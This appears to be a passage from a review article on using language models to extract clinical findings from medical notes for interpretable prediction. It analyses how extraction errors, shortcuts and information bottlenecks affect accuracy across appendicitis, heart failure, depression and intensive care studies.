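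Some predictors accept missing values directly. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes a pipeline for children with suspected appendicitis that predicts with XGBoost, the tree-based method also used in the Dutch appendicitis model HIVE. At each branch, XGBoost learns which way to send patients whose value is missing. The pipeline calculates the Alvarado score only when all its items are available, so the example note would not get a score.

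Bateni and Abdolali also put fixed checks between the language model and the predictor. For instance, the checks replace a temperature outside 35 to 42 °C with a missing value. This would catch a misplaced decimal point, but it wouldn't catch "fever: yes" for a patient who denied having a fever, because "yes" is a permitted answer.

The study's results provide little evidence about extraction from real notes, because its notes were generated from structured hospital records and then rewritten by a language model. The variable list also includes length of stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives at the hospital.

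### How an extraction error weakens a finding

The likelihood ratio of a finding is its frequency among patients with the disease divided by its frequency among those without it. A symptom present in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it has a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the prior odds of disease by this ratio gives the odds after the finding is observed.

Now suppose an extractor has sensitivity s and specificity c for this symptom, and makes errors equally often in cases and controls. If the symptom is truly present in a share a of cases and b of controls, the ratio for an extracted "yes" is

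LR = [a·s + (1 − a)(1 − c)] / [b·s + (1 − b)(1 − c)]

With s = 0.90 and c = 0.95, the extractor reports the symptom in 0.72 + 0.01 = 73% of cases and 0.18 + 0.04 = 22% of controls, so the ratio falls to 3.3. The table also shows the ratio for an extracted "no" and the resulting probabilities for a patient whose starting probability is 50%.

| Extractor | Ratio for "yes" | Ratio for "no" | Probability after "yes" | Probability after "no" |
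|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 4.0 | 0.25 | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95 | 3.3 | 0.35 | 76.8% | 25.7% |
| Sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.90 | 2.6 | 0.54 | 72.5% | 35.0% |

In this example, extraction errors weaken a "no" more than a "yes". With the worst extractor, patients marked "no" have a 35% chance of disease instead of 20%, because many of them do have the symptom.

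False positives weaken a "yes" most when the finding is rare. The language model in the 2026 study by Schipper and colleagues detected pain migration with a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.88. Among 100 patients without appendicitis, about five have a recorded migration. The model would detect it in four or five of them and wrongly report it in 11 others. For the 36% and 5% above, the formula gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5 instead of 7.2. It would give 4.6 for one of the study's emergency physicians, who had a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.97.

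That is a large loss for an important finding, but a prediction rarely depends on one finding alone. If other findings support the same prediction, the probability may hardly change.

### Questions written by clinicians

An early system of this kind used a language model to answer questions written by clinicians. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, had Flan-T5, an openly available model, read hospital notes and answer questions such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" A linear model then made the prediction from the answers. Each answer could be a plain yes or no, or a number between 0 and 1:

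f = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that Flan-T5 gives to the two words.

To measure the cost of extraction errors, the team asked about the ten most common diagnosis codes in their data. They trained one linear model on the codes the hospital had recorded and others on Flan-T5's answers. These are the AUCs:

| Input to the linear model | Readmission within 30 days | Death in hospital | Groups of diagnoses |
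|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded codes | 0.645 | 0.697 | 0.798 |
| Extracted, yes or no | 0.589 | 0.699 | 0.651 |
| Extracted, as a number | 0.614 | 0.752 | 0.705 |
| As a number, plus two general questions | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.719 |

Extraction lowered the AUC for readmission by 0.03 to 0.06. The larger drop for diagnosis groups is partly an artefact, because those groups were defined by diagnosis codes.

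The extracted numbers predicted deaths better than the codes did, even though Flan-T5 often got the codes wrong. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) put its average F1 on the ten codes at about 0.42. The numbers may reflect more than the named diagnosis. For example, if a note describes a very sick patient, Flan-T5 may lean towards "yes" on several questions at once. One of the two general questions, whether the condition is life-threatening, is also close to asking for the outcome. McInerney and colleagues warn against questions such as "Is the patient at risk of death?" because the answer would itself need explaining.

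The readable weights did help the team find errors. For chest X-ray reports, a radiologist on the team wrote 105 questions and then checked the weights. In one report, Flan-T5 had correctly found consolidation, a typical sign of pneumonia, but the linear model counted it against pneumonia. The error was therefore in the weights, not the extraction. Another weight counted a sign of pneumothorax against atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), although pneumothorax can cause atelectasis. The team suspects that radiologists who find a pneumothorax often don't also report the atelectasis. If so, this weight, like the asthma rule, reflects what doctors did rather than how the disease works.

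### What the appendicitis forms got wrong

The Dutch appendicitis study measured the effect of extraction errors more directly. Schipper and colleagues had 336 emergency reports, half of them from patients with appendicitis. They used 100 to develop instructions for Qwen 2.5, a 14-billion-parameter model, and compared its answers on the other 236 with their own labels. Two emergency physicians filled in the same forms. The table gives sensitivity and specificity for some of the 16 findings.

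| Finding | Language model | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 0.91 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.82 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
| Loss of appetite | 0.83 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.98 | 0.59 / 0.99 |
| Pain migration | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.97 | 0.89 / 0.97 |
| Fever | 0.77 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.98 / 0.92 |
| Rebound tenderness | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 |
| Onset of pain | 0.85 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.99 |

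The physicians also made errors, and one of them missed about four in ten mentions of lost appetite. The language model did worst on the onset of pain. Its instructions were to answer "not reported" unless the report stated whether the pain began suddenly or gradually, but it often guessed. It also had trouble with symptoms that changed over time, such as continuous pain that later came in attacks.

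Despite these errors, HIVE's AUC was almost as high with the language model's forms as with the physicians'. HIVE also uses measurements that the language model does not extract. For example, the hospital measured the temperature of 99% of patients, so a missed mention of fever in the text may not have mattered much.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how much errors in the findings lower HIVE's AUC. With shorter instructions, the language model filled in 91.0% of the answers correctly instead of 92.9%, yet HIVE's AUC dropped from 0.911 to 0.871. The first physician was more accurate than the second (96.1% against 95.1%) but gave HIVE a slightly lower AUC. The effect probably depends on which findings are wrong. Clarifications, including that Dutch doctors write "N+" and "N−" for nausea, raised the accuracy for that finding from 82% to 94%. The final test had only 68 patients, though, so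 the smaller differences in AUC may be due to chance.

Schipper and colleagues trained HIVE on the researchers' labels, so it could not adapt to the language model's mistakes. A predictor trained on extracted findings, as in CHiLL, can learn to give less weight to a finding that the extractor often gets wrong. But its weights then reflect both a symptom's medical importance and the quality of its extraction, so a clinician who sees a small weight for pain migration cannot tell whether the symptom matters little or was poorly extracted.

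### Rare findings and misleading averages

Spiero and colleagues fine-tuned two Dutch encoders to classify each of nine chest-infection findings as present, absent or not reported. With 1,600 training notes, the encoders' average F1 scores over the nine findings were 0.74 and 0.69. Performance generally levelled off after about 800 notes. Results were poorest for confusion and chills, and more training notes did not improve the results for confusion. Only about 1% of patients had recorded confusion, so 1,600 notes contain around 16 examples. Poor performance on confusion is a serious gap because confusion is a warning sign in pneumonia.

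The same encoders reached an average F1 of only 0.08 when the team used them with written instructions instead. This is weak evidence against instructing language models, because the team had attached a text generator to models that were not built to write, and for most findings the result gave the same answer for every note. Qwen, a larger model designed to follow instructions, did much better on the appendicitis reports. However, *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, a German study of emergency notes, found that a fine-tuned encoder was more reliable than a Mistral model working from instructions, particularly on negation.

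Spiero and colleagues extracted findings to help predict hospital admission or death, but they did not test whether the findings improved the predictions.

The largest comparison of extractors is the November 2026 benchmark by Mukherjee and colleagues. They tested how well 46 language models identified 29 conditions, such as diabetes or weight loss, in 380 American hospital notes. The best F1 was 72.5%. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. The reference labels also limit what the scores can show, because only one junior reader labelled each note and nobody measured how often two readers would agree.

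An extractor with a higher F1 is not necessarily better for a pipeline. The correct answer was "yes" for about 15% of the benchmark, so each model's specificity can be calculated from its published recall and precision. The last two columns show the results of the formula above for a symptom found in 80% of cases and 20% of controls.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Specificity | Ratio for "yes" | Ratio for "no" |
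|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6% | 69.7% | 72.5% | 94% | 3.1 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 83.1% | 70.3% | 98% | 3.5 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.5% | 20.1% | 32.8% | 37% | 1.2 | 0.50 |

GPT-4 has a lower F1 than Llama 3.3 70B, but a positive result from GPT-4 is stronger evidence that the patient has the condition. The smallest of the three models finds most conditions only because it flags so many, so a positive result from it is almost no evidence. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Canadian notes, where a small Llama model had a sensitivity of 0.97 but was right in only 40% of the cases it flagged.

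Averages over many conditions also hide large differences between them. In the benchmark, the Claude models had an estimated F1 of 93% for hypertension and 77% for drug abuse, so a hospital needs the figures for the findings that its own predictor uses.

### A hybrid extractor for long COVID

Bai and colleagues combined their dictionary with a fine-tuned encoder that detects whether each symptom is present. They trained it on 30 notes from one New York centre and a public dataset, and tested it on 30 more notes from the centre and 100 from ten other American health systems. The average F1 was 0.82 at the original centre and 0.76 elsewhere. The system lists symptoms but does not predict a diagnosis.

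Those scores cover only the second step, because the annotators judged symptoms that the dictionary had already found. To estimate how many symptoms the dictionary misses, the team ran GPT-4 on 20 notes. The dictionary found 640 correct mentions, GPT-4 found 180, and together they found 706, so the dictionary missed at least 66. GPT-4 missed far more, but it was better at deciding whether the symptoms it found were present, with an F1 of 98%. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4, because it was judged only on mentions it had found.

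Many of the encoder's errors came from lists. When a doctor wrote "negative for" before a long series of symptoms, the encoder often marked the later ones as present, probably because they were too far from the negation. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* describes a similar problem in Japanese notes, where the negation comes after the symptoms. In "Diarrhea, nausea negative", even a human reader may not know whether the patient has diarrhoea.

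Such errors are particularly harmful because doctors use these lists for many symptoms at once. One misread "negative for" can wrongly add five symptoms to a patient's record, whereas the calculation above treats each error separately. A predictor can't use other findings to compensate for one mistake if they are all wrong together.

The encoder also tended to label a symptom as current when the note recorded only a "history of" it. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* describes related mistakes with family history. It also reports that the models sometimes missed conditions that a note only implied, such as probable diabetes in a patient who regularly takes metformin. The Dutch language model made the opposite mistake when it inferred, without support, how the pain had started, so developers have to decide how much inference they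 want.

### A full pipeline for heart failure

Tang and colleagues extended the process to diagnosis, using the German discharge summaries of 846 patients. Their system expands abbreviations, translates the text into English, links it to SNOMED CT and predicts one of four outcomes: no heart failure or one of three types. The types differ in ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat.

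| Stage | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding abbreviations | Two English datasets | 83.3% and 62.3% correct |
| Translation | None on these notes | |
| Linking to standard terms | English hospital notes | F1 of 78.8% |
| Linking to standard terms | English research abstracts | F1 of 46.8% |
| Linking to SNOMED CT | 120 links from the German notes, rated by cardiologists | 74% correct |
| Predicting the diagnosis | 846 patients | F1 of 65.3% |

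The abbreviation results are for the setting used in the pipeline; the best setting reached 96.1% and 64.5%. Multiplying the figures would not give a total error, because they come from different texts and measure different things. The team also did not test how much the final F1 would improve if one stage were perfect, whereas Schipper and colleagues did so by having physicians fill in the forms.

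The predictor is a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features much as logistic regression does. Each SNOMED CT concept gets a number that rises with its frequency in the patient's summary and falls with the number of patients whose summaries contain it. The system also adds every broader concept above it in the hierarchy. This helps with rare terms, because a type of chest pain that never occurred in training still counts as chest pain. But it also makes the weights harder to interpret, because the effect of one phrase is spread over several concepts.

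The system has no separate step for negation, which Tang and colleagues leave to future work. SNOMED CT has codes for some negated findings, but where the system does not link to one, it may count "no chest pain" as chest pain. The concepts also lose details of severity, which may help explain why the system correctly classified only 25% of patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction, compared with 86% of those without heart failure.

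The F1 may still overstate how well the pipeline would work for early diagnosis, because doctors write discharge summaries after they have made the diagnosis. The team found no explicit heart failure diagnoses in a keyword search, but the extracted concepts included "Depression of left ventricular systolic function". That is a legitimate finding for a cardiologist, but it is close to a diagnosis of the patient's type of heart failure.

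### The extractor is still a black box

In all these systems except the dictionary, a language model determines whether a finding is present, and McInerney and colleagues concede that this step "remains opaque". The surgeon can see that "pain migration: yes" raised the probability, but not why the model output "yes".

Suppose a report says "typical story for appendicitis" without describing the pain. An extractor might record that the pain had migrated. It would make this mistake more often for patients who do have appendicitis, so the error calculation above, which assumes equal error rates, would no longer apply. The false answers could even improve the AUC. The surgeon would then see migrated pain as the reason for a prediction that came from a colleague's opinion.

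Explaining the predictor does not reveal such errors. Schipper and colleagues used SHAP to measure how much each finding contributed to HIVE's predictions, and the pattern was nearly the same for all four sets of forms. They take this as a sign that the model's reasoning was stable, but the pattern also did not reflect the lower AUC that came with the shorter instructions.

Clinicians can check the findings themselves, which is the main advantage over an end-to-end model. Checking is easier if the extractor quotes the words behind each answer, as the models did in the benchmark by Mukherjee and colleagues, who used a program to check that the quotations occurred in the notes. A quotation makes a false "yes" easy to spot, but the clinician has to reread the note to find a missed symptom, because it has no quotation.

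Hospitals can also measure the extractor's errors before they use its output. *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline*, a study of lymphedema (swelling caused by a build-up of lymph fluid), warns that undetected systematic errors can invalidate later analyses, and recommends checking a sample by hand for each new variable. A random sample has to be large to measure errors on rare findings precisely. Only about 6% of the Dutch emergency reports mentioned unusually frequent urination, so even with 236 reports, the estimated sensitivity of 0.86 had a margin of error of 0.18.

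## Whether deciding through symptoms costs accuracy

Even an extractor that made no mistakes would leave out information. The appendicitis form has no entry for the 18 hours of pain in the example note, so a predictor that receives only the form cannot use that fact. In theory, losing information can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. Yet in several experiments, models that decided through symptoms predicted better than models that received the whole text.

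### The information argument

Call the text X, the findings computed from it C, and the true label Y. The entropy H(Y) measures uncertainty about the label in bits. It is 1 bit if half the patients have appendicitis and 0 if all of them do. The mutual information between the label and the text is the average drop in that uncertainty once somebody knows the text:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

If C depends on nothing but X, then

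I(Y;C) ≤ I(Y;X)

This is the data processing inequality. Extracting findings from a note cannot add information about the patient.

If g is the extractor and f is any rule for predicting from the findings, then f(g(X)) is a rule for predicting from the text. The best predictor from the text is therefore at least as good as the best predictor from the findings on the same population, whether by AUC, F1 or any other measure. Blackman and Veerapen's comparison of explainable models with all models has the same structure. The information about the label lost by using only the findings is I(Y;X) − I(Y;C), which is what the text still adds for somebody who already knows the findings. This loss is zero if the findings capture everything in the text that bears on the label.

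The inequality no longer applies if the form contains information from outside the note. HIVE, the Dutch appendicitis model, also receives measured vital signs, and a surgeon who fills in a form at the bedside may add what the patient said. An extractor's general medical knowledge may help it interpret "began around the navel", but doesn't count as outside information because it contains nothing about the particular patient.

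A more serious limit is that the inequality compares the best possible predictors, which no developer has. A real model makes some errors because its input doesn't determine the answer, and others because it learned imperfectly from limited data. Deciding through findings may add errors of the first kind but prevent more of the second. With 500 labelled notes, a developer can estimate a weight for each of eight findings fairly well, whereas an end-to-end model has to learn from the same notes which of thousands of words matter and how they combine. Doctors chose the findings, so the list also adds knowledge that the 500 notes may not contain.

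### How a shortcut can reverse the order

Shortcuts can reverse the accuracy ranking even with unlimited training data. In an invented example, a hospital has equal numbers of patients with and without appendicitis. Notes mention migrating pain for 60% of those with appendicitis and 20% of those without. Because of the residents' template, the word "denies" appears in 80% of notes for patients with appendicitis and 20% of notes for the others. Within each group, mentions of migrating pain are unrelated to the use of "denies". At a second hospital, the figures for migrating pain are the same, but "denies" appears in half the notes in each group.

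| Rule | Correct at the first hospital | Correct at the second |
|---|---|---|
| Predict appendicitis if the pain migrated | 70% | 70% |
| Best rule from migration and "denies", learned at the first hospital | 80% | 50% |

At the first hospital, "denies" is stronger evidence than migration, so the best rule follows the word whenever the two conflict and in effect ignores the pain. The word and migration together provide 0.36 bits of information about the diagnosis there, compared with 0.12 bits for migration alone. At the second hospital, both figures are 0.12 bits, and the rule learned at the first is no more accurate than a coin toss.

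The inequality holds at both hospitals, but it compares predictors fitted to and tested on the same population. Dataset transfer tests a predictor on a population it was not fitted to. A findings-only model can be more accurate in that test because its input never included the misleading word.

### Depression through nine symptoms

Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022) ran this comparison on real text in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*. They used three datasets of Reddit users, which differ in how their creators chose the depressed users and the controls.

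| Dataset | Depressed users | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| RSDD | About 9,000 who reported a diagnosis, without their posts in mental health forums | About 107,000 matched users |
| eRisk | 214 who reported a diagnosis | 1,493 |
| TRT | 6,805 members of a depression forum | 57,155 users of AskReddit, a general question forum |

The team wrote 70 to 145 text patterns for each of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, such as variants of "can't sleep". A program searched a large body of posts for matches, including posts from 127 mental health forums, and dropped matches that were cheerful, hypothetical, negated or about somebody else. The team used the remaining posts to train nine small symptom classifiers built on BERT's word vectors. They then froze these classifiers and trained a second network to predict depression from the classifiers' outputs on a user's first 400 posts.

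They varied how much information from the posts reached the second network. In the strictest of the trained versions, the network received nine symptom scores per post. In a looser version, it received symptom vectors, the numbers inside each classifier just before its final score. Another version used the nine scores plus one score not tied to a symptom, which training could use for anything that helped. The unconstrained version had no symptom classifiers, so the second network worked directly from BERT's vectors. For comparison, they also counted pattern matches and applied a threshold.

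The table gives F1 followed by AUC. The averages are calculated from the published results for all nine combinations of training and test data.

| Model | Trained and tested on TRT | Trained on TRT, tested on RSDD | Average, same dataset | Average, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unconstrained | 0.82 / 0.98 | 0.22 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.93 | 0.36 / 0.80 |
| Nine scores plus a free one | 0.79 / 0.95 | 0.21 / 0.59 | 0.69 / 0.92 | 0.41 / 0.78 |
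| Symptom vectors | 0.77 / 0.96 | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.43 / 0.83 |
| Symptom scores | 0.64 / 0.92 | 0.35 / 0.78 | 0.55 / 0.88 | 0.43 / 0.83 |
| Counting patterns | 0.46 / – | 0.35 / – | 0.40 / – | 0.39 / – |

When trained and tested on the same dataset, the models rank as the inequality predicts, and Nguyen and colleagues describe BERT as a loose upper bound for the constrained models. The ranking largely reverses when the models are tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, where even counting patterns has a slightly higher average F1 than BERT.

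Adding the free score raised F1 on TRT from 0.64 to 0.79, so the posts contained a lot of useful information that the nine scores had missed. But it lowered F1 on RSDD from 0.35 to 0.21, so much of that information was useful only on TRT. This is probably because of the choice of controls. AskReddit users write about different things from members of a depression forum, so a model can learn the topics instead of the illness. For one depressed user, the posts that most influenced BERT were about daily life, including worries about life after college, while those that most influenced the symptom model described low mood, lack of pleasure and low self-esteem.

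F1 exaggerates the reversal, however. When BERT was trained on TRT and tested on eRisk, its F1 was 0.15 against 0.41 for the symptom scores, but the AUCs were 0.84 and 0.85. BERT ranked the users almost as well, but the fixed cutoff of 0.5 did not suit the new data. A hospital could adjust the cutoff using some labelled local cases. On average, the AUC of the symptom scores was 0.05 lower than BERT's within a dataset and about 0.03 higher under transfer, although BERT did better when the models were trained on RSDD and tested on eRisk (0.84 against 0.80).

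The two versions also differ in more than whether they decide through symptoms. The symptom classifiers had learned from a large extra collection of posts that the BERT version never used, which may account for some of their advantage under transfer. The team used BERT without fine-tuning because a pilot study had found that fine-tuning did not help transfer. Fine-tuning could still have raised BERT's scores within each dataset, in which case deciding through symptoms lowers scores there by more than the table shows.

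Some of that drop in accuracy comes from poor symptom extraction. On 900 hand-labelled posts, the symptom classifiers' F1 ranged from 0.54 for loss of interest to 0.87 for eating problems. Loss of interest was also among the symptoms that mattered most. Removing it lowered F1 for depression by 0.13, while removing self-harm lowered it by 0.17 and removing sleep lowered it by 0.04.

Nobody in these datasets had a clinical assessment. The datasets use belonging to a depression forum or writing "I was diagnosed" as a proxy for depression, and all three come from one website. The results are good evidence that a symptom bottleneck can remove shortcuts, but they give a poor estimate of how large the effect would be between two hospitals.

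### More symptoms and better labels

Pattern matching is a crude way to teach a model about symptoms. In *Symptom Identification for Interpretable Detection of Multiple Mental Disorders*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used human labels instead. Thirty-one volunteers, some of them psychiatrists, labeled 8,554 Reddit sentences for 38 symptoms to create the PsySym dataset. A classifier trained on it converts each post into 38 probabilities, one for each symptom, and a network like Nguyen and colleagues' uses them to make the diagnosis.

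The team tested classifiers for nine disorders, including depression and autism, on 5,624 people who had reported a diagnosis and 20,981 controls. Average F1 was 43.7% for word counts, 51.5% for BERT and 55.5% for the 38 symptoms. The symptom score rose to 57.1% when the team gave less weight to symptoms that the writer denied, was unsure about or attributed to someone else.

Here the symptom model outperformed the BERT baseline without any change of dataset. This is compatible with the inequality, because the symptom model had learned from thousands of labelled sentences that the BERT baseline had not been trained on. The baseline also seems to have used fixed sentence vectors, as in the earlier study.

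Another possible reason is that the "symptom" probabilities partly measure whether somebody writes like a member of a mental health forum, which is close to the label itself. To teach the symptom classifier what ordinary posts look like, Zhang and colleagues added 83,779 sentences by people who had never written in such forums. The controls in the diagnosis task had never written in them either. The team did not test its models on users chosen by a different rule, which would have helped to separate the explanations.

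Song, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Flexible Modeling for Mental Disorder Detection*, start from the trade-off in question: end-to-end models may predict better, but they often lack the domain-based interpretation that decision support needs. Their alternative has no separate extractor. A single network encodes both the post and sentences that describe each symptom, taken from diagnostic criteria and self-tests. For symptom i with m descriptions, it computes

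dᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ sim(post, description j)

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. A linear layer then makes the prediction from these similarities alone, nine of them for depression.

The team had 85,377 posts from forums about four disorders and from random other forums, and trained every model 30 times. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the four disorders:

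| Encoder | Fine-tuned, no symptoms | Nguyen and colleagues' pipeline | Symptom similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.2% | 88.2% | 89.5% |
| RoBERTa | 89.7% | 89.3% | 90.6% |

The symptom pipeline performs about as well as a fine-tuned BERT baseline, and the similarity model scores about one point higher. The team reports the improvement as statistically significant, but the 30 runs reuse the same posts, so they provide less evidence than 30 separate samples would.

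It is also doubtful how much of that model's success comes from the symptoms. When Song and colleagues retrained it with descriptions of borderline personality disorder symptoms, its F1 for detecting depression was 88.3%, compared with 89.6% with depression symptoms and 88.6% for plain RoBERTa. The similarities had not been trained on symptom labels, and the network could apparently use them to capture any differences between the forums.

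Transfer to other datasets was also disappointing. On eRisk, AUC was 79.5% for the similarity model and 78.1 to 78.8% for the others. On RSDD, all of them scored close to chance, at 50.5 to 52.0%. One possible reason is that they had learned to recognise posts from mental health forums, which RSDD leaves out. A model built around symptoms can still fail to transfer if all it learns from its training labels is to recognise a forum.

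### Fifty questions about an intensive care note

The closest test on doctors' notes, which differ from Reddit posts, is the ClinStructor study of deaths in intensive care. Karthikeyan and colleagues had a large language model propose 20 questions for each of 1,000 admission notes and rate each question's importance. They grouped the 20,000 questions by wording and name, and kept the 50 groups with the highest total importance. The questions cover topics such as age, medication, vital signs and earlier operations. The model then answered all 50 for every patient, writing "N/A" if the note did not contain the answer. The researchers trained a smaller language model to predict death from these answers.

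The team fine-tuned eight small models on the answers and, separately, on the full notes. They used 7,078 notes for training and 2,050 for testing.

| Extractor | Small model | AUC, 50 answers | AUC, full note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.869 | 0.882 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.815 | 0.856 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | Meditron3 8B | 0.860 | 0.889 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.819 | 0.862 |

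Using the full note gave a higher AUC in all eight pairs, by 0.013 to 0.043. The published results have no confidence intervals, but by a standard approximation, a single AUC on this test set has a margin of error of about ±0.015. The smallest difference could therefore be chance, but eight differences in the same direction are unlikely to be. AUC fell most for the two smallest models when they decided through symptoms, which is surprising if one expects structured input to help weak models most.

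Adding questions had diminishing returns. LLaMA 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.849 with ten questions and 0.854 with 50. Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUC of only 0.741 with ten questions but reached 0.849 with 20. Between 40 and 50% of the answers were "N/A", so the typical patient had 25 to 30 usable answers out of 50.

This is probably the best available estimate of how much accuracy a bottleneck loses on clinical notes, but this bottleneck lets a lot of information through. The answers are free text, one question asks for the primary diagnosis, and a fine-tuned language model makes the final prediction. Karthikeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the method shows which information was available to the model but not how each answer affected the result. Replacing the language model with a sum of readable weights might lower accuracy further. The researchers also expect the fixed format to help models move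 between hospitals, but they trained and tested on notes from the same source.

### When the explainable system is the complicated one

Rare diseases are sometimes offered as an example of accuracy lost to explanation. Islam, Jamal and Alkhathlan (2026), in *Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset*, built a system that ranks 1,727 diseases for a published case and writes an explanation with supporting evidence. They measured the ranking by mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

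MRR = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

where rᵢ is the position of the right diagnosis for case i. A case scores 1 if the right disease comes top and 0.25 if it comes fourth.

On 10,895 test cases, the full system had an MRR of 0.391, while one of its components, a linear classifier based on weighted word counts, reached 0.420 alone. The classifier put the right disease in the top ten in 63% of cases, against 55% for the full system.

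The loss came from how the system combined its components. To choose candidate diseases, it gave a weight of 1.5 to a keyword search that had an MRR of only 0.215 on its own, and a weight of 0.75 to the word-count classifier. A disease that the classifier ranked highly could so drop down the list, or off it, before the final scoring. The explanations did not cause the loss, because the system wrote them after the ranking was final.

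Islam and colleagues also found that adding similar past cases as evidence lowered MRR from 0.391 to 0.355 while their explanation quality scores rose. They describe this as a trade-off, but they let the extra cases influence the ranking when they could have used them only for the explanation. The quality scores are also weak evidence. A program computed "usefulness" and three similar ratings from an explanation's length and the number of evidence items and alternatives in it, so citing more evidence raises the scores whether or not a doctor finds the explanation useful.

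The more accurate classifier is arguably also easier to inspect, because it gives each word a weight for each disease, although the weights are on words rather than clinical findings.

### Word counts against neural networks

Ahmed's October 2026 comparison, described earlier, had a similar result. On the 240 test texts, a linear classifier using word counts made three errors, while a fine-tuned model with nine billion parameters made 11. The 95% intervals for their accuracy, 96.4 to 99.6% and 92.0 to 97.4%, overlap slightly.

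Ahmed did not keep the large model's individual predictions and so could not run a paired test, which uses only the texts that one model gets right and the other wrong. The p-value would have been between 0.008, if the large model also missed all three texts that the linear model missed, and 0.057, if the two models' errors did not overlap. The difference is therefore probably real. Ahmed also chose the best version of the large model by its score on the test set, which should have raised its reported accuracy.

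The task suits a classifier that matches distinctive words. It covers 24 diseases with 50 descriptions each. The descriptions average 31 words, and nobody has documented who wrote them. The linear classifier might well do worse on a long note full of denied symptoms and old diagnoses, and Ahmed does not claim that the result would carry over.

Simple methods can also match or beat complex ones on real clinical reports. *Accurate and Reliable Classification of Unstructured Reports on Their Diagnostic Goal* (Rietberg, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used 823 Dutch reports to test how well classifiers could determine why patients with multiple sclerosis had an MRI scan: for diagnosis, to check progression, or to monitor for complications. Logistic regression on word counts had an average F1 of 0.83 over the three classes, and BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, had 0.82 after fine-tuning. Two other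 Dutch encoders reached only 0.67 and 0.63, although one of them was trained on medical text.

A difference of 0.01 is not meaningful here, because only 21 reports belonged to the monitoring class, which counts for a third of the average, so a few reports can noticeably change the result. The team tested on one report at a time and trained on all the others. Because the reports came from about 360 patients, the training data often included other reports on the same patient.

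BERTje was still right 89% of the time when given only the five words that SHAP ranked highest in each report, and 87% of the time when given the report without them. Words throughout the report evidently indicate the reason for the scan, so modelling how the words relate adds little. This helps explain why word counts were enough.

### Topics as a middle way

Topic models group words into larger units without anyone having to define symptoms. A program searches unlabelled notes for topics, which are lists of words that tend to occur together, and then represents each note by the strength of each topic in it. In *Topic Modeling for Interpretable Text Classification From EHRs*, Rijcken, Kaymak and colleagues (2022) used topics and logistic regression to predict violence on a psychiatric ward in Utrecht. They had notes from 4,280 admission periods, 425 of which involved violent patients.

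The team compared 17 topic algorithms with different numbers of topics, 3,210 models in all, and scored the readability of each as

interpretability = coherence × diversity

Coherence measures how often the top words of a topic occur near each other, and diversity is the share of top words that are not repeats across topics. Across all models, interpretability and predictive accuracy were not correlated. The relationship was positive within some algorithms and slightly negative within others. LDA, the best-known method, came last on both measures.

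This is evidence against the idea that more readable features must predict less well, but only for features of this kind. The formula contains no human judgement, and Rijcken and colleagues note that coherence does not always match what people find readable. A coherent topic is also not a clinical finding, and a clinician cannot tell from it whether a patient threatened somebody or denied doing so.

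The best AUC was slightly below 0.8, almost as good as the best earlier result for this problem. But it came from a model that used every word in each topic, while the readable version uses only the top 20 words. The team also trained no end-to-end model, so the study compares readable models with each other and provides little evidence of how much accuracy is lost by choosing any of them.

### How strong the end-to-end side has become

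Most of these comparisons use BERT or a related model as the baseline, which is out of date. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 15 large generative models with five BERT-type encoders on hospital notes. They fine-tuned the encoders for each task, while the strongest generative models worked from instructions without training examples.

In predicting death in hospital from notes written in the first 24 hours, the best encoder, GatorTron, had an AUC of 88.0%. GPT-5 reached 89.8% and DeepSeek-R1 90.8%, even though GatorTron's pretraining data included notes from the same database. The generative models did better still on full discharge summaries, with an AUC of up to 97.9%, but those summaries may reveal the outcome.

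A symptom pipeline that matches BERT's accuracy could therefore still be much less accurate than the best predictions a hospital can get from the text. Pipelines should benefit from the same progress, because the strongest generative models can also extract the symptoms. None of these studies compared a pipeline built on such a model with the same model predicting directly, which is the comparison a hospital would now need.

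Leaving something out can help a real model, even though the best possible predictor could not get worse with more information. In *ClinicRealm*, GPT-5 predicted death with an AUC of 97.6% from discharge summaries alone, but only 92.0% when it was also given structured records such as measurements.

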